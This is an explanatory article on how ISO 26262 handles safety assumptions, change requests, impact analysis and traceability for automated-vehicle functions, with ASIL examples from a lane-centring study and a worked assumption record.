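# Traceability and change management for safety assumptions under ISO 26262 in automated vehicles

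## ISO 26262, automated driving and what a safety assumption is

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the current one in December 2018. Both adapt IEC 61508, an older general standard for industrial equipment, to road vehicles. A revision is under way. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, has listed the vocabulary part as due for revision since July 2024, with a working draft of its successor. The standard has no direct force of law in the United States or the European Union, but according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018), a manufacturer that followed it has better grounds in a product liability case for arguing that it worked to the state of the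 art.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, limits "functional safety" to hazards that arise when electronics malfunction and expressly excludes their nominal performance. It applies, for example, if a car drifts out of its lane because the power supply to its camera failed. If the car drifts because the camera worked as designed but could not make out worn markings in low sun, the hazard falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. Schildbach notes that this gap hardly matters for airbags or stability control but is a major challenge for automated vehicles.

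### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task under some conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the driving at Levels 3 to 5. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend it to work, such as road type, speed and weather.

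### The safety lifecycle

ISO 26262 covers a product's life from concept to disposal. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) is a public example of the early steps. Written for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it applies the concept phase of the standard's 2011 edition to a generic lane-centring system.

Work begins with the item definition, which sets out the item's intended behaviour, limits and interfaces. The item is the system, or combination of systems, that delivers a vehicle-level function. Becker and colleagues included the lane sensors, the control module and the driver's switches and displays in their item. They treated the steering and brakes as black boxes outside it and assumed that both worked properly.

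The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers identify how each function could malfunction, then pair each malfunction with driving situations where it could hurt someone. Each pairing is a hazardous event. The lane-centring study examined 24 functions and 48 driving situations and identified five vehicle-level hazards. Engineers then rate the hazardous events and write safety goals, which are top-level requirements such as preventing the car from leaving its lane because the system steers too little.

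The functional safety concept turns those goals into requirements (47 for the lane-centring system) and allocates them to a preliminary architecture, a first sketch of which component does what. Typical requirements are to detect a fault, warn the driver and reach a safe state, meaning a mode of operation without unreasonable risk. A technical safety concept then assigns more detailed requirements to hardware and software. Developers build these, integrate them step by step, verify each level against its requirements and validate the result in the vehicle. Production, operation, service and decommissioning follow.

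ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) report from experience that much of the car industry treats the safety case as a task to finish at the end, although ISO 26262 lets teams revisit earlier steps. They warn that an argument written last tends to be shaped by whatever evidence already exists. They want engineers to develop the safety case alongside the system from the start and keep updating it once vehicles are on the road.

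### How a hazardous event gets its rating

The HARA gives each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and is how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It covers anyone who could avert the harm, including people outside the vehicle.

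A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Schildbach's shortcut of adding the three numbers gives the same results as the table. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum, or any rating of zero, means "QM" (quality management), for which ordinary good engineering is enough. A potentially fatal event can therefore get a low ASIL if it is rare or easy to control.

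In one event from the lane-centring study, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. Becker and colleagues rated this event for a Level 2 car whose driver has stopped paying attention. The appendix volume of NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) rates the same hazard on the same road with an attentive driver.

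| | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
| Result | ASIL B | ASIL D |

The electronics, the road and the crash are the same in both columns. The ASIL differs by two steps only because of an assumption about what the person in the driving seat is doing. That difference affects much of the design. In Schildbach's account, the permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures is 100 per billion hours at ASIL B and 10 per billion hours at ASIL D.

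The analysts doubted that drivers would be attentive, citing reports of people misusing Level 2 systems, one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. For Levels 4 and 5, they found no clear guidance on controllability in the standard, so they assigned C3 throughout as a cautious convention, not a measured value.

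### Where safety assumptions enter

A safety assumption is a statement that engineers take as true without yet having proof, and on which an analysis, requirement or argument depends. An example is "the driver is watching the road". Every lifecycle needs such assumptions because the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) takes place before the design is finished and long before the first customer uses the vehicle.

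Becker and colleagues list seven key assumptions and state beside each what follows if it does not hold. One assumption is that the brake and stability control module supplies the vehicle's speed. If a design uses individual wheel speeds instead, they write, engineers should modify the speed requirements. These notes are unusually helpful because an engineer who changes the speed source years later can see at once what to revisit.

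The main types of safety assumption can be illustrated with a hypothetical Level 3 motorway pilot that drives on divided motorways and hands back control before the exit.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) determines which events its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) contains. In the lane-centring study, a departure from a divided highway typically leads to a collision with a roadside obstacle, while a departure on an undivided road leads to a head-on collision. If the HARA is based on the assumption that the vehicle drives only on divided motorways, it need not rate the head-on collision.

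Assumptions about the driver enter through the controllability rating and again through timing. Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, break down the time available between a fault and a hazardous event as follows:

fault-tolerant time = diagnostic test interval + fault reaction time + safe tolerance time

The first term is the time the system needs to run its diagnostic test, the second is the time from detection to the safe state, and the third is the remaining margin. If the safe state is "the driver has taken over", the second term includes the driver's reaction time, so a slower driver leaves less margin. A motorway pilot that responds to a failure by stopping in its lane also relies on the driver behind to notice and brake.

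The preliminary architecture brings in assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. Becker and colleagues point out that an unintended swerve can receive a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because the brake analysis assumes that the driver still has working steering. Some assumptions of this type are never written down. According to Schildbach, ISO 26262 itself tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function leaves the vehicle safe. This is reasonable for cruise control but not for a motorway pilot whose driver is reading, because the system has to keep steering through the fault. Schildbach was writing about the 2011 edition and expected the 2018 edition to address this.

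Failure rates also depend on how the hardware is used. ISO defines the base failure rate as that of a hardware element "in a given application use case". A part used for an hour a day in a private car faces different heat and wear in a shuttle that runs around the clock. The exposure rating likewise depends on a usage profile. The E4 in the table above reflects a judgement that cars spend more than 10% of their operating time at high speed on divided highways.

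Suppliers add conditions of use. A chip maker often develops a safety element out of context (SEooC), a part designed to assumed requirements rather than for a particular vehicle, and ships it with a safety manual. Schildbach gives the example of a control unit whose manual lists 3 failures per billion hours, counting both dangerous and harmless faults. If all 3 are counted against the ASIL D limit of 10, 7 remain for the rest of the hardware. But if the manual's figure assumes, for example, an external monitoring circuit and the carmaker leaves that circuit out, this calculation is no longer valid. ISO 26262 requires customer and supplier to agree on who is responsible for what across the lifecycle. They can record such conditions in that agreement, but someone still has to read them.

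### What changes after launch

An airbag controller may run the same software for the life of the car, but an automated driving function rarely goes that long without changing, and the changes are of several kinds.

Software releases are the most familiar kind of change, and they can reach a whole fleet over the air. Retraining a perception network on new data is subtler, because the network may start making mistakes in different situations while its input and output formats and written requirements stay the same. New sensors have different ranges, blind spots and failure rates. Widening the ODD to include night driving, higher speeds or another city adds situations that the original HARA did not cover. A robotaxi company may also change its operating procedures without modifying the vehicle, for example by cleaning the sensors less often or assigning more cars to each remote operator.

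Each change to the system also weakens the safety evidence already collected. Schildbach observes that statistical road testing, strictly speaking, allows no changes to the system during the test, so miles driven before a release are weaker evidence about later software. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring that continues after over-the-air updates and gives early warning when a vehicle's behaviour departs from that of the type-approved system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses BMW's Level 3 Personal Pilot as an example, acknowledges that real conditions may differ from what developers assumed. It describes, among other measures, a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre (one that brings the car to a safer condition, for instance by stopping) in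 the customer fleet.

### True when written, false later

In the earlier example, the Level 2 car with the attentive driver was rated C1 and ASIL B. Becker and colleagues cite an owner's manual for a system that may alert the driver and disengage within five seconds if it detects no engagement. A later release of the driver-monitoring software might extend this to thirty seconds because customers found the alerts annoying. If nobody revisited the HARA, its version number, approval and C1 rating would stay the same, even though more drivers would look away for longer and the event would have moved towards ASIL D.

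The change in that story was to a different part of the vehicle. Automation makes such cases more likely. Martin and colleagues argue that ISO 26262's method of examining one item at a time suits automated driving less well, because automated functions depend so heavily on one another.

A safety assumption can also fail without any engineering change. After months without incident, drivers may come to trust the system and start using their phones, or a road authority may alter its lane markings. ISO defines a baseline as the approved version of work products, items or elements that serves as a basis for change. A carmaker's baseline records what the engineers approved, so it would stay the same in both cases and would not show that the drivers or the road had changed.

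The central problem in managing safety assumptions is that an assumption can become false without anyone editing the document that contains it. The change-management clause of ISO 26262 works through change requests. The monitoring release would at least produce one, and a trace link from the five-second limit to the C1 rating could lead an engineer back to the HARA. Drivers' phone use produces no change request, so the manufacturer learns of it only if someone is watching the fleet and knows which assumption to compare the data with.

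## What ISO 26262 requires when something changes

A release that lengthens the driver-monitoring limit from five seconds to thirty starts with a change request, which the carmaker must handle as ISO 26262 requires. The main rules are in clause 8 of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. Part 2, on safety management, adds rules for comparing a new project with the older product it builds on. ISO sells the full text and publishes only the opening pages for free. A company that has to prove compliance needs the licensed text, because a paraphrase conveys what each requirement is about but loses its exact terms.

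A company that claims compliance with ISO 26262 must meet every requirement unless it has tailored its safety activities in a way that shows the requirement does not apply, or it has a rationale for not complying and someone has evaluated that rationale under Part 2. Notes and examples are guidance only. This affects change management because some of what engineers treat as a requirement, such as who approves a change, appears only in a note.

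### From request to change report

Synopsys, which sells chip designs to the car industry, says in *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development* that the purpose of the clause is to analyse and control changes to safety-related work products, items and elements throughout the safety lifecycle. A work product is a documented result that the standard requires, such as a HARA report or a test specification. An element is any part of an item, down to a single hardware part or software unit. The clause has 13 numbered requirements in five groups, according to *ISO 26262*, a compliance index from S-CORE, an open-source project for in-car software.

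Four of the requirements concern planning. The team must set up the process before anyone changes a work product. It must decide which work products, items and elements the process covers, including everything the standard places under configuration management, the controlled storage of identified versions. It must also schedule when the process will apply to each of them. Early drafts change many times a day, so a formal request for every edit would halt the work, but the later the process starts, the more early decisions go unrecorded. Finally, the process must include requests, analysis, a decision with its rationale, implementation with verification, and documentation.

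Each change request needs a unique identifier, a date, a reason, an exact description of the change and the configuration it starts from. For the monitoring release, the reason might be that customers find the alerts annoying, and the description might be "raise the no-engagement limit from 5 to 30 seconds". The configuration would name the current software release and the camera hardware, because a change that is acceptable on one version can be dangerous on another. A 30-second limit may be tolerable in a car whose cabin camera separately detects a sleeping driver, but not in a cheaper variant without that camera. These five entries are a minimum, and companies add their own. S-CORE's *Process Requirements*, for instance, include an ASIL and links to the affected work products.

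ITEA's *Data Model Specification*, a process model that a European research project built around the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, lists three sources of change requests, all of which arise during development rather than on the road: a safety problem that a team member notices, a flaw in the documents that a team receives as input, and a flaw in the documents it produces.

The next step is the impact analysis, which the team must carry out for every request. It covers the item involved, its interfaces and the items connected to it, and it must address five matters:

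- the type of change, such as correcting an error, adapting a function, enhancing it or removing it;
- the work products that have to change, and the other work products and elements that the change affects;
- the other companies affected, if several firms share the development, and how to involve them;
- the potential effect on functional safety;
- the schedule for making and verifying the change.

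A good analysis of the monitoring release would list the software requirements, the owner's manual and the HARA, and would involve the camera supplier. It would also assess whether the C1 controllability rating is still justified, as part of the effect on functional safety.

When a work product changes, the team must also return to the lifecycle phase it belongs to and repeat the later phases in line with the standard. If the controllability rating changes, the team returns to the concept phase and works forward through the safety goals, safety concepts, design and tests. If the change only corrects a coding error, the team returns to software development and repeats the verification from there.

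How much work the team repeats therefore depends on how well it did the impact analysis. An analyst who classifies the thirty-second limit as a software parameter will send the change back to the software phase. The team can then test the new value thoroughly, confirm that the alert comes after exactly thirty seconds, and release it without anyone opening the HARA. Every later step would follow the process, but the impact analysis would have wrongly left the HARA off its list of affected work products.

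Authorised persons then use the analysis to accept, reject or delay the request. The standard does not specify who they must be, but a note lists the project manager, the safety manager, the person responsible for quality assurance and the developers involved as typical examples. If they accept a request, they also decide who will make the change and by when, taking account of the interfaces involved.

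Company practice can differ from this order. Murphy (2021), in *Change Management for Functional Safety*, summarises Synopsys's process for automotive chip designs and places the decision to accept, reject or delay a change last, after implementation, verification and validation. In ISO 26262, evaluation comes before implementation. A final decision is useful as a release gate, but a company that relied on it alone would implement changes before anyone had authorised them.

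A rejected change request stays on file with the reason for the rejection. The record is useful if somebody proposes the same change again, and also because a rejection can rest on an assumption. For example, a team might reject a redundant steering sensor because the driver is always there as a backup. That reason no longer holds once the function moves from Level 2 to Level 3, and only the old record shows that anyone relied on it.

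The team must carry out accepted changes and verify them as planned. If a change affects safety-related functions, the company must update the functional safety assessment and the applicable confirmation reviews before it releases the item. In the assessment, someone sufficiently independent of the project judges whether the item achieves functional safety. Confirmation reviews are similar checks on key work products such as the HARA. The impact analysis also determines whether these updates are required, because a change that the analyst has marked as having no safety effect does not trigger them.

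Clause 8 produces four work products:

| Work product | What it records |
|---|---|
| Change management plan | What the process covers, when it applies and which steps it has |
| Change request | Identifier, date, reason, exact description and starting configuration |
| Impact analysis and change request plan | Effects of the change, the decision, who makes the change and when |
| Change report | What changed, in which versions, and the planned deployment date |

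The change report holds a planned date. Which cars actually received an update is a matter for the UN's software-update rules.

### The comparison at the start of a project

A carmaker that develops a motorway pilot for a new model usually starts from the pilot in the old one. Part 2 of ISO 26262 requires the carmaker to do an impact analysis before deciding which safety work to repeat. Subclause 6.4.3 applies to the whole item and requires the team to determine whether it is a new development, a modification of an existing item, or an existing item in a changed environment.

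A new development must go through the full lifecycle. For the other cases, Applied FuSa's podcast episode for safety engineers, *Impact Analysis* (2025), separates changes to the requirements from changes to the implementation. Revising a safe state or a fault-tolerant time interval changes the requirements. Replacing a microcontroller that the supplier no longer makes changes the implementation, and the podcast describes this as fairly common. The team must work out how each change affects functional safety and which safety activities it requires.

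The changed environment is the category that matters most for automated driving. Applied FuSa's examples include a sensor in a new position, a wider range of temperature or humidity, higher speeds, and a function that moves from highways to rural or urban roads. In that last case, the item still falls under the analysis even if its hardware and software are unchanged, because its HARA covers only the old roads. Widening the ODD is therefore a safety-relevant change under ISO 26262.

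Subclause 6.4.4 covers the reuse of a single element, such as a camera module or a software library. According to Applied FuSa, reuse alone triggers the analysis, even if no one has modified the element. The team checks whether the operational context has changed and whether the element still meets its safety requirements. It then identifies the necessary safety activities, including re-evaluating earlier assumptions, and checks that the existing documentation is sufficient to integrate the element. Even if nothing has to change, the analysis is useful evidence for the safety case because it shows why the old results still apply.

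Both this comparison and the study of a single change request go by the name "impact analysis", and the two are easy to confuse.

| | At the start of a project | For each change request |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Part 2, 6.4.3 and 6.4.4 | Part 8, clause 8 |
| Trigger | A new project, or reuse of an element | A request with its own identifier |
| Compared with | The earlier item, or the element's earlier use | The configuration named in the request |
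| Decision | Which safety activities the project needs | Whether to make the change, and what to repeat |

The distinction is clear for a car that gets a new model every seven years, but much less clear for an automated driving system with a release every few weeks, because the standard does not specify how many updates amount to a new project. A company could treat five years of releases as change requests, each starting from the previous release. Suppose the monitoring limit rises from five seconds to eight, then to twelve, and eventually to thirty. Each step looks small, but the C1 rating was based on five seconds. Applied FuSa argues that impact analysis makes sense at times other than the start of a project. For a system like this one, periodically comparing the current configuration with the one described in the HARA would catch such drift, but the change-request process does not explicitly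 require this comparison.

The comparison at the start also determines how much work the team can save. Subclause 6.4.5 lets a team tailor its safety activities by leaving some out or doing them differently, provided that the safety plan records this and a rationale explains why the remaining work is sufficient. Applied FuSa notes that the activities teams drop for unchanged elements are often safety analyses and verification measures. Dropping them is reasonable if the element and its surroundings are the same, but if an assumption about the surroundings has failed, the team has dropped the work most likely to reveal it. The rationale for tailoring is therefore itself a safety assumption and deserves the same scrutiny as the ratings in the HARA.

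### The records that an analyst needs

A complete impact analysis depends on complete records, which three other clauses of Part 8 govern. Clause 6 requires each safety requirement to have a status, an ASIL and an identifier that stays the same throughout the lifecycle. Each requirement must also be traceable to its source, to the requirements or design that realise it, and to the specification of its verification. For example, an engineer should be able to trace a requirement to detect a steering fault to the safety goal above it, the software that detects the fault and the test that checks that software. The clause mentions efficient impact analysis as a benefit of this traceability.

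Murphy quotes the two aims of Clause 7, which covers configuration management. A company must be able to uniquely identify each work product and reproduce it, along with the conditions under which the team created it, at any time. It must also be able to trace the relations and differences between earlier and current versions. Murphy says the clause is short because IATF 16949, the car industry's quality-management standard, already covers the subject. For ordinary software, the conditions of creation include the compiler and its settings. For a perception network, it would make sense to include the training data, labelling rules and training settings, because nobody can rebuild the version that passed the tests without them.

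Clause 10 covers documentation. Every document must have a title, an author, an approver, a revision identifier, a change history and a status, and readers must be able to tell which revision is current. Documents must also be organised so that relevant information is easy to find. An engineer can therefore find out who approved the C1 rating and in which revision. The reasons for the rating should also be recorded, since Part 3, which covers the HARA, requires a defined rationale for each estimate of severity, exposure and controllability. However, the standard does not specify how detailed a rationale must be. "Driver can correct by steering" is a rationale, but an engineer who reads it five years later will not learn that the rating relied on a five-second alert.

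### When a supplier's assumptions do not fit the vehicle

Part 2 requires the developer of a safety element out of context (SEooC) to base the work on assumptions about the element's intended use and surroundings. It also requires someone to establish that these assumptions hold when the element is integrated into a real item. Because this happens at integration, the duty falls mostly on the carmaker or the supplier who builds the larger system.

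Under Part 10, the guideline to the standard, a team that finds an assumption does not match starts the change-management process of clause 8 with an impact analysis. If the control unit's failure rate assumes an external monitoring circuit that the vehicle lacks, the team may find that another part of the vehicle already does the monitoring and accept the difference. Otherwise it may change the vehicle, for instance by adding the circuit, have the supplier change the control unit, or choose a different one. ISO describes Part 10 as informative only, so these outcomes are advice. Part 2, however, requires the company to establish that the assumptions are valid, and a company that finds a mismatch and does nothing has not met that requirement.

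The arrangement is weaker when customers buy standard parts. Part 8 normally requires customer and supplier to agree on their responsibilities, but ISO exempts off-the-shelf elements that a supplier developed as an SEooC and did not build to order for specific safety requirements. Carmakers buy operating systems, communication software and many chips this way. A note to the exemption refers the reader to the validation duty in Part 2. Without a development agreement, the customer gets the assumptions from the safety manual and may depend on the purchase contract to learn of later changes to them.

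Some suppliers analyse the effects of changes themselves. Murphy reports that Synopsys checks each requested change for its effect on the "assumptions of use", the conditions that customers have to respect. Synopsys counts among its key deliverables the safety manual and a table of how the hardware can fail and what share of those failures its diagnostics catch. If a supplier updates both after every change, customers can compare them with their own records, but they still need to know which of their safety requirements relied on the old versions.

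### Which duties cover assumptions

The 2018 edition also sets explicit duties about assumptions outside its change-management clause. Part 3 requires the team to identify the assumptions that matter for an ASIL and to validate them on the integrated item. If the safety concept relies on the driver or someone else to act, the team must specify those actions and the means available for them. These duties do not require each assumption to have its own identifier and links.

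| Duty | Status in the 2018 edition |
|---|---|
| Give each safety requirement a permanent identifier, a status and an ASIL | Explicit |
| Link each safety requirement to its source, its realisation and its verification | Explicit |
| Identify assumptions that matter for an ASIL and validate them | Explicit |
| Establish that an SEooC's assumptions hold in the vehicle | Explicit |
| Give each assumption its own identifier | Implied at most |
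| Link each assumption to the ratings and requirements that depend on it | Implied at most |
| Name the field data that would show an assumption to be false | No general requirement |

There is a practical argument for reading the implied duties into the text. Clause 8 requires the analyst to identify every affected work product. If the HARA depends on a five-second alert and no record connects the two, the analyst can find the connection only by remembering it or by rereading the whole HARA. A company that wants to keep meeting clause 8 as staff change over the years more or less needs recorded links.

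A second, less demanding reading fits the wording better. ISO 26262 requires identifiers and links for safety requirements but uses the weaker word "identify" for the assumptions behind an ASIL, which suggests that the difference is deliberate. A numbered list at the back of the HARA would satisfy that wording, and a column of remarks probably would too. An assessor who insisted on a separate database of assumptions would be asking for good practice that the standard does not require.

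The same fact therefore gets strong or weak protection depending on how an engineer phrases it. "The driver-monitoring system shall alert the driver within five seconds" is a safety requirement, with an identifier, an ASIL and a test. "Drivers are attentive", written in the remarks column of a HARA, is tracked only by the document's version number. Engineers can turn some assumptions into requirements, and it is worth doing so wherever the vehicle controls the matter. They cannot do this for assumptions about the behaviour of other road users or the quality of lane markings, because no requirement on the car can make those assumptions true.

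### What the 2018 edition altered

The sequence from change request to report is largely the same in both editions. The larger differences concern older products and the analysis at the start of a project. For systems already on the market when the standard appeared, ISO stated in 2011 that "only the modifications" had to follow ISO 26262. Under the 2018 edition, teams instead tailor the safety lifecycle to the alteration. For example, if a brake controller from 2009 receives a new interface for automated driving, a team using the 2011 edition could apply the standard only to the interface, even though the rest of the controller was designed for a driver ready to brake. Under the 2018 edition, how far back in the lifecycle the team must go depends on the nature of the alteration.

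ISO also moved the rules for the initial comparison to Part 2. In the 2011 edition they were in Part 3, in a clause on starting the safety lifecycle. ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions of Part 2 shows new titles for subclauses 6.4.3 (impact analysis for the item) and 6.4.4 (reuse of an element). Subclause 6.4.3 used to cover the planning of safety activities, which is now in 6.4.6. A safety plan from 2015 that cites "Part 2, 6.4.3" therefore refers to planning, and a reader who looks up that number in the current edition will find the wrong rule.

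The 2018 edition added a subclause that requires organisations to maintain a process for resolving the safety anomalies they identify. This gives them a formal way to handle a problem that somebody notices, such as one clearly reported from the field. It helps less when an assumption gradually becomes less valid, because somebody first has to recognise the trend as an anomaly.

### What counts as the item

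Each of these analyses starts from the item, but engineers find it hard to decide where an item ends in newer vehicles. The boundary was easier to draw in the NHTSA study, where lane centring had its own control module. In a centralised, software-defined vehicle, one computer may run lane keeping, emergency braking, parking and a motorway pilot, all using the same cameras and perception network. Retraining that network to recognise cyclists better changes all four functions.

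A carmaker can keep one item for each function and list the network as an element of each. This stays close to ISO 26262's definition of an item and keeps each HARA short enough to read. However, when the network changes, the team must examine four items with different assumptions. The team may have assumed walking pace for the parking function and no pedestrians for the motorway pilot. A retrained network that detects cyclists sooner but reacts more often to shadows could be an improvement in a car park but a hazard at 120 km/h.

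Alternatively, the carmaker can define the whole automated driving system as a single item. The standard permits this because an item may be a combination of systems. Interactions between functions then fall inside the item's boundary, where the HARA can address them. This partly answers the objection of Martin and colleagues to analysing one item at a time. But the item becomes so large that nearly every release modifies it, and the analyst learns nothing useful from finding that the item is affected.

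Developers can also build the shared software as an SEooC, with the items defined elsewhere. S-CORE similarly treats Part 3, which contains the item definition and the HARA, as outside its scope and the responsibility of the system integrator. The platform's developers can then work without knowing every vehicle, but they cannot see which hazard ratings depend on their software. Safety therefore depends on the assumptions they pass on and on the integrator's check.

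ISO 26262 does not specify which of these is right, and the choice matters less than whether a change to shared software is traced to every HARA that relies on it. If each function is its own item, each shared element needs links to all the items that use it. If there is one large item, the links inside its HARA must be fine enough to single out the affected ratings. With an SEooC, the links have to run between companies.

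### The third edition

Work on a third edition is well advanced. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work on Part 3 to 21 October 2024 and renames that part from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The standard is evidently still organised around the item, though the title alone cannot show whether the committee has redefined it.

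ISO closed comments on a second working draft of Part 8 on 3 March 2026. On 14 October 2026 it opened a twelve-week ballot on the Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. The ballot ends around 6 January 2027. Parts 5 and 10 entered the same stage on the same day. The published scope of the draft Part 8 still lists change management and configuration management among the supporting processes and still excludes nominal performance.

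The publication date is less certain. Omnex, a consultancy that trains car suppliers, forecast in its *Automotive Standards Update* that the Draft International Standard would come out in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the second quarter of 2028. The ballot opened about a year ahead of that forecast, so publication may also come earlier, but a large number of comments could take up the time gained. Omnex also lists gaps it wants the committees to close, including the validation of machine learning, driver monitoring and handover, and safety checks while the vehicle is running. Until the new edition appears, companies that claim compliance work to the 2018 text.

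## How assumptions are linked to safety analyses, with a worked example

ISO 26262 requires an analyst to identify every work product that a change affects, but companies can decide how to link an assumption to the ratings and requirements that depend on it. One method is to give each assumption its own record, linked to everything that relies on it. When something changes, engineers follow the links and check each item they reach.

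### What an assumption record contains

The record below is for a fictional motorway pilot that drives in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h. If its main computer fails, a backup channel detects the fault and brakes the car to a stop. All the numbers are illustrative, and ISO 26262 does not prescribe the record's ten fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A-12 |
| Statement | The detection range of 80 m is longer than the distance the car needs to stop |
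| Source | Sensor supplier's safety manual, version 2.1, and a stopping-distance calculation |
| Owner | Lead engineer for braking safety |
| Limits of validity | Speed up to 60 km/h, fault reaction within 0.5 s, braking of at least 6 m/s² |
| Evidence | Track tests from 60 km/h on a dry road |
| Dependent artefacts | Sensor requirement SR-40, safety-case claim G-5 |
| Monitoring signal | Distance at which customers' cars first detect stationary vehicles |
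| Version | 1, in baseline 4.2 |
| Rationale | The car needs 31 m, so 80 m leaves room for wet roads. The team rejected a longer-range sensor because of its cost |

The identifier has to stay the same when the wording changes. The S-CORE project builds its requirement identifiers from the type of requirement, the part of the system and a keyword, so a reader can roughly guess a requirement's content from its identifier.

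An assumption should be stated precisely enough that it could be shown to be false. S-CORE automatically checks requirements for weak words, including "about", "some" and "really". "The sensors see about 80 m" would fail this check because it contains "about".

The source is where the claim came from, and the evidence is what the team has done to confirm it. A team with full proof would not need to call the claim an assumption, so the evidence field mostly shows how far the confirmation has progressed. The owner is a role, not a named person, because people change jobs.

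The limits of validity are the most useful field when the design later changes, because an engineer can compare them with a new speed or a new brake without understanding the whole analysis. S-CORE has two validity fields, which record the first release to which a requirement applies and the release at which it stops applying. These fields help with planning, but they don't help an engineer notice that the vehicle drives faster in release 2.0 than the analysis allowed for.

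To track versions, Eclipse S-CORE's *Requirements Guideline* describes a hash, a short code calculated from the requirement that changes with any edit. The project requires a rationale only for its top-level requirements. Assumptions need one at lower levels too, because choosing 80 m is a fairly low-level decision and a later engineer will want to know the reason for it.

### Link types, and which way a change travels

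A link to "the HARA" is of little use if the HARA has several hundred rows. Eclipse S-CORE's *Traceability concept* (2025) therefore requires links between single requirements, at least for safety-relevant work products. The project's main link types are these:

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| satisfies | A detailed requirement | The higher-level requirement it helps to meet |
| covers | A requirement | An assumption of use that it already meets |
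| violates | A possible failure in a safety analysis | The part of the architecture it concerns |
| mitigated by | A possible failure in a safety analysis | The requirement or assumption of use that deals with it |
| verifies | A test | The requirement it checks |

An assumption of use is something that a component's safety concept needs but the component cannot provide. Another component may provide it, in which case engineers link the two. If the assumption is general and the platform can meet it, they link it to a top-level requirement. Whatever the platform cannot meet alone goes into the safety manual for the customer, who also has to verify it. Eclipse S-CORE wants the supplying team to deliver ready-made integration tests for this verification. Some of these assumptions are very broad. For example, Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Manual Template* starts by assuming that the customer builds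 the platform into a safe system.

Link names need to be consistent. S-CORE's process requirements use "covers" for the link between a component and another component's assumption of use, the guideline uses "satisfies", and Eclipse S-CORE's *Building blocks concept* uses "fulfills". A person can work out that these are roughly the same relation, but a program that follows links by name would treat them as three different ones.

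Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Analysis Process Requirements* also requires a written argument for why the mitigation of each failure in a safety analysis is sufficient. At least one mitigating requirement must have an ASIL as high as that of the feature or component under analysis. If a HARA rating rises and the team raises the feature's ASIL to match, this check would flag a mitigation that stayed at the old level. But S-CORE leaves the HARA to the carmaker, so the carmaker has to add its own link type, such as "relies on", between an assumption and whatever depends on it.

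For impact analysis, the direction of a link matters as much as its type. A detailed requirement points up to the requirement it satisfies, but a change travels down: an edit to the upper requirement affects the detailed one. The analyst can picture each link as an impact arrow, which runs from x to y if a change to x could affect y. The search is then:

A₀ = {the changed artefact}

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ {every y with an impact arrow from some x in Aₖ}

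stop when Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ

The analyst collects every artefact one arrow away from the change, then every artefact one arrow away from those, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. The search always ends, even if the links form a loop, because each artefact can join the set only once.

S-CORE specifies a tool that works this way, with some exceptions. It follows "satisfies" links only downwards, and it follows certain links between artefacts in different repositories in both directions. It skips "verifies" links because the project expects tests to fail once the code has changed, so the automated test run should reveal the effect.

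The reason for skipping tests holds when a developer changes an interface, but not when the operating conditions widen, because a test of stopping the car from 60 km/h will still pass after the speed limit rises to 130 km/h. S-CORE has a separate check that removes a requirement's "fully tested" mark if the requirement changes and its linked tests do not, but this works only if somebody has edited the requirement.

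Following "satisfies" links only downwards can also miss affected requirements. Suppose a developer relaxes a component's fault reaction time from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. The requirement above it may no longer hold, but a downward search won't find it. Following every link both ways would find it, but would also return everything connected to the change by any chain of links, which in a well-linked project is nearly the whole project.

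Others can copy these rules, although S-CORE has not yet shown how well they work. The project has already automated the check that every lower-level requirement has a parent, but it gives the impact tool only third priority for automation.

### How S-CORE handles a change request

According to Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description*, a change request is the only way to add a feature or change the scope of an existing one. A contributor writes the request. The project lead and the safety, security and quality managers review it with a member of the architecture group and accept or reject it. If they accept it, a development team makes the change and closes the request after showing, for example with tests, that the change was effective.

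Eclipse S-CORE's *Impact Analysis Template* calls for the analyst to find affected work products through the existing links and to record the effort, the verification methods and the people involved.

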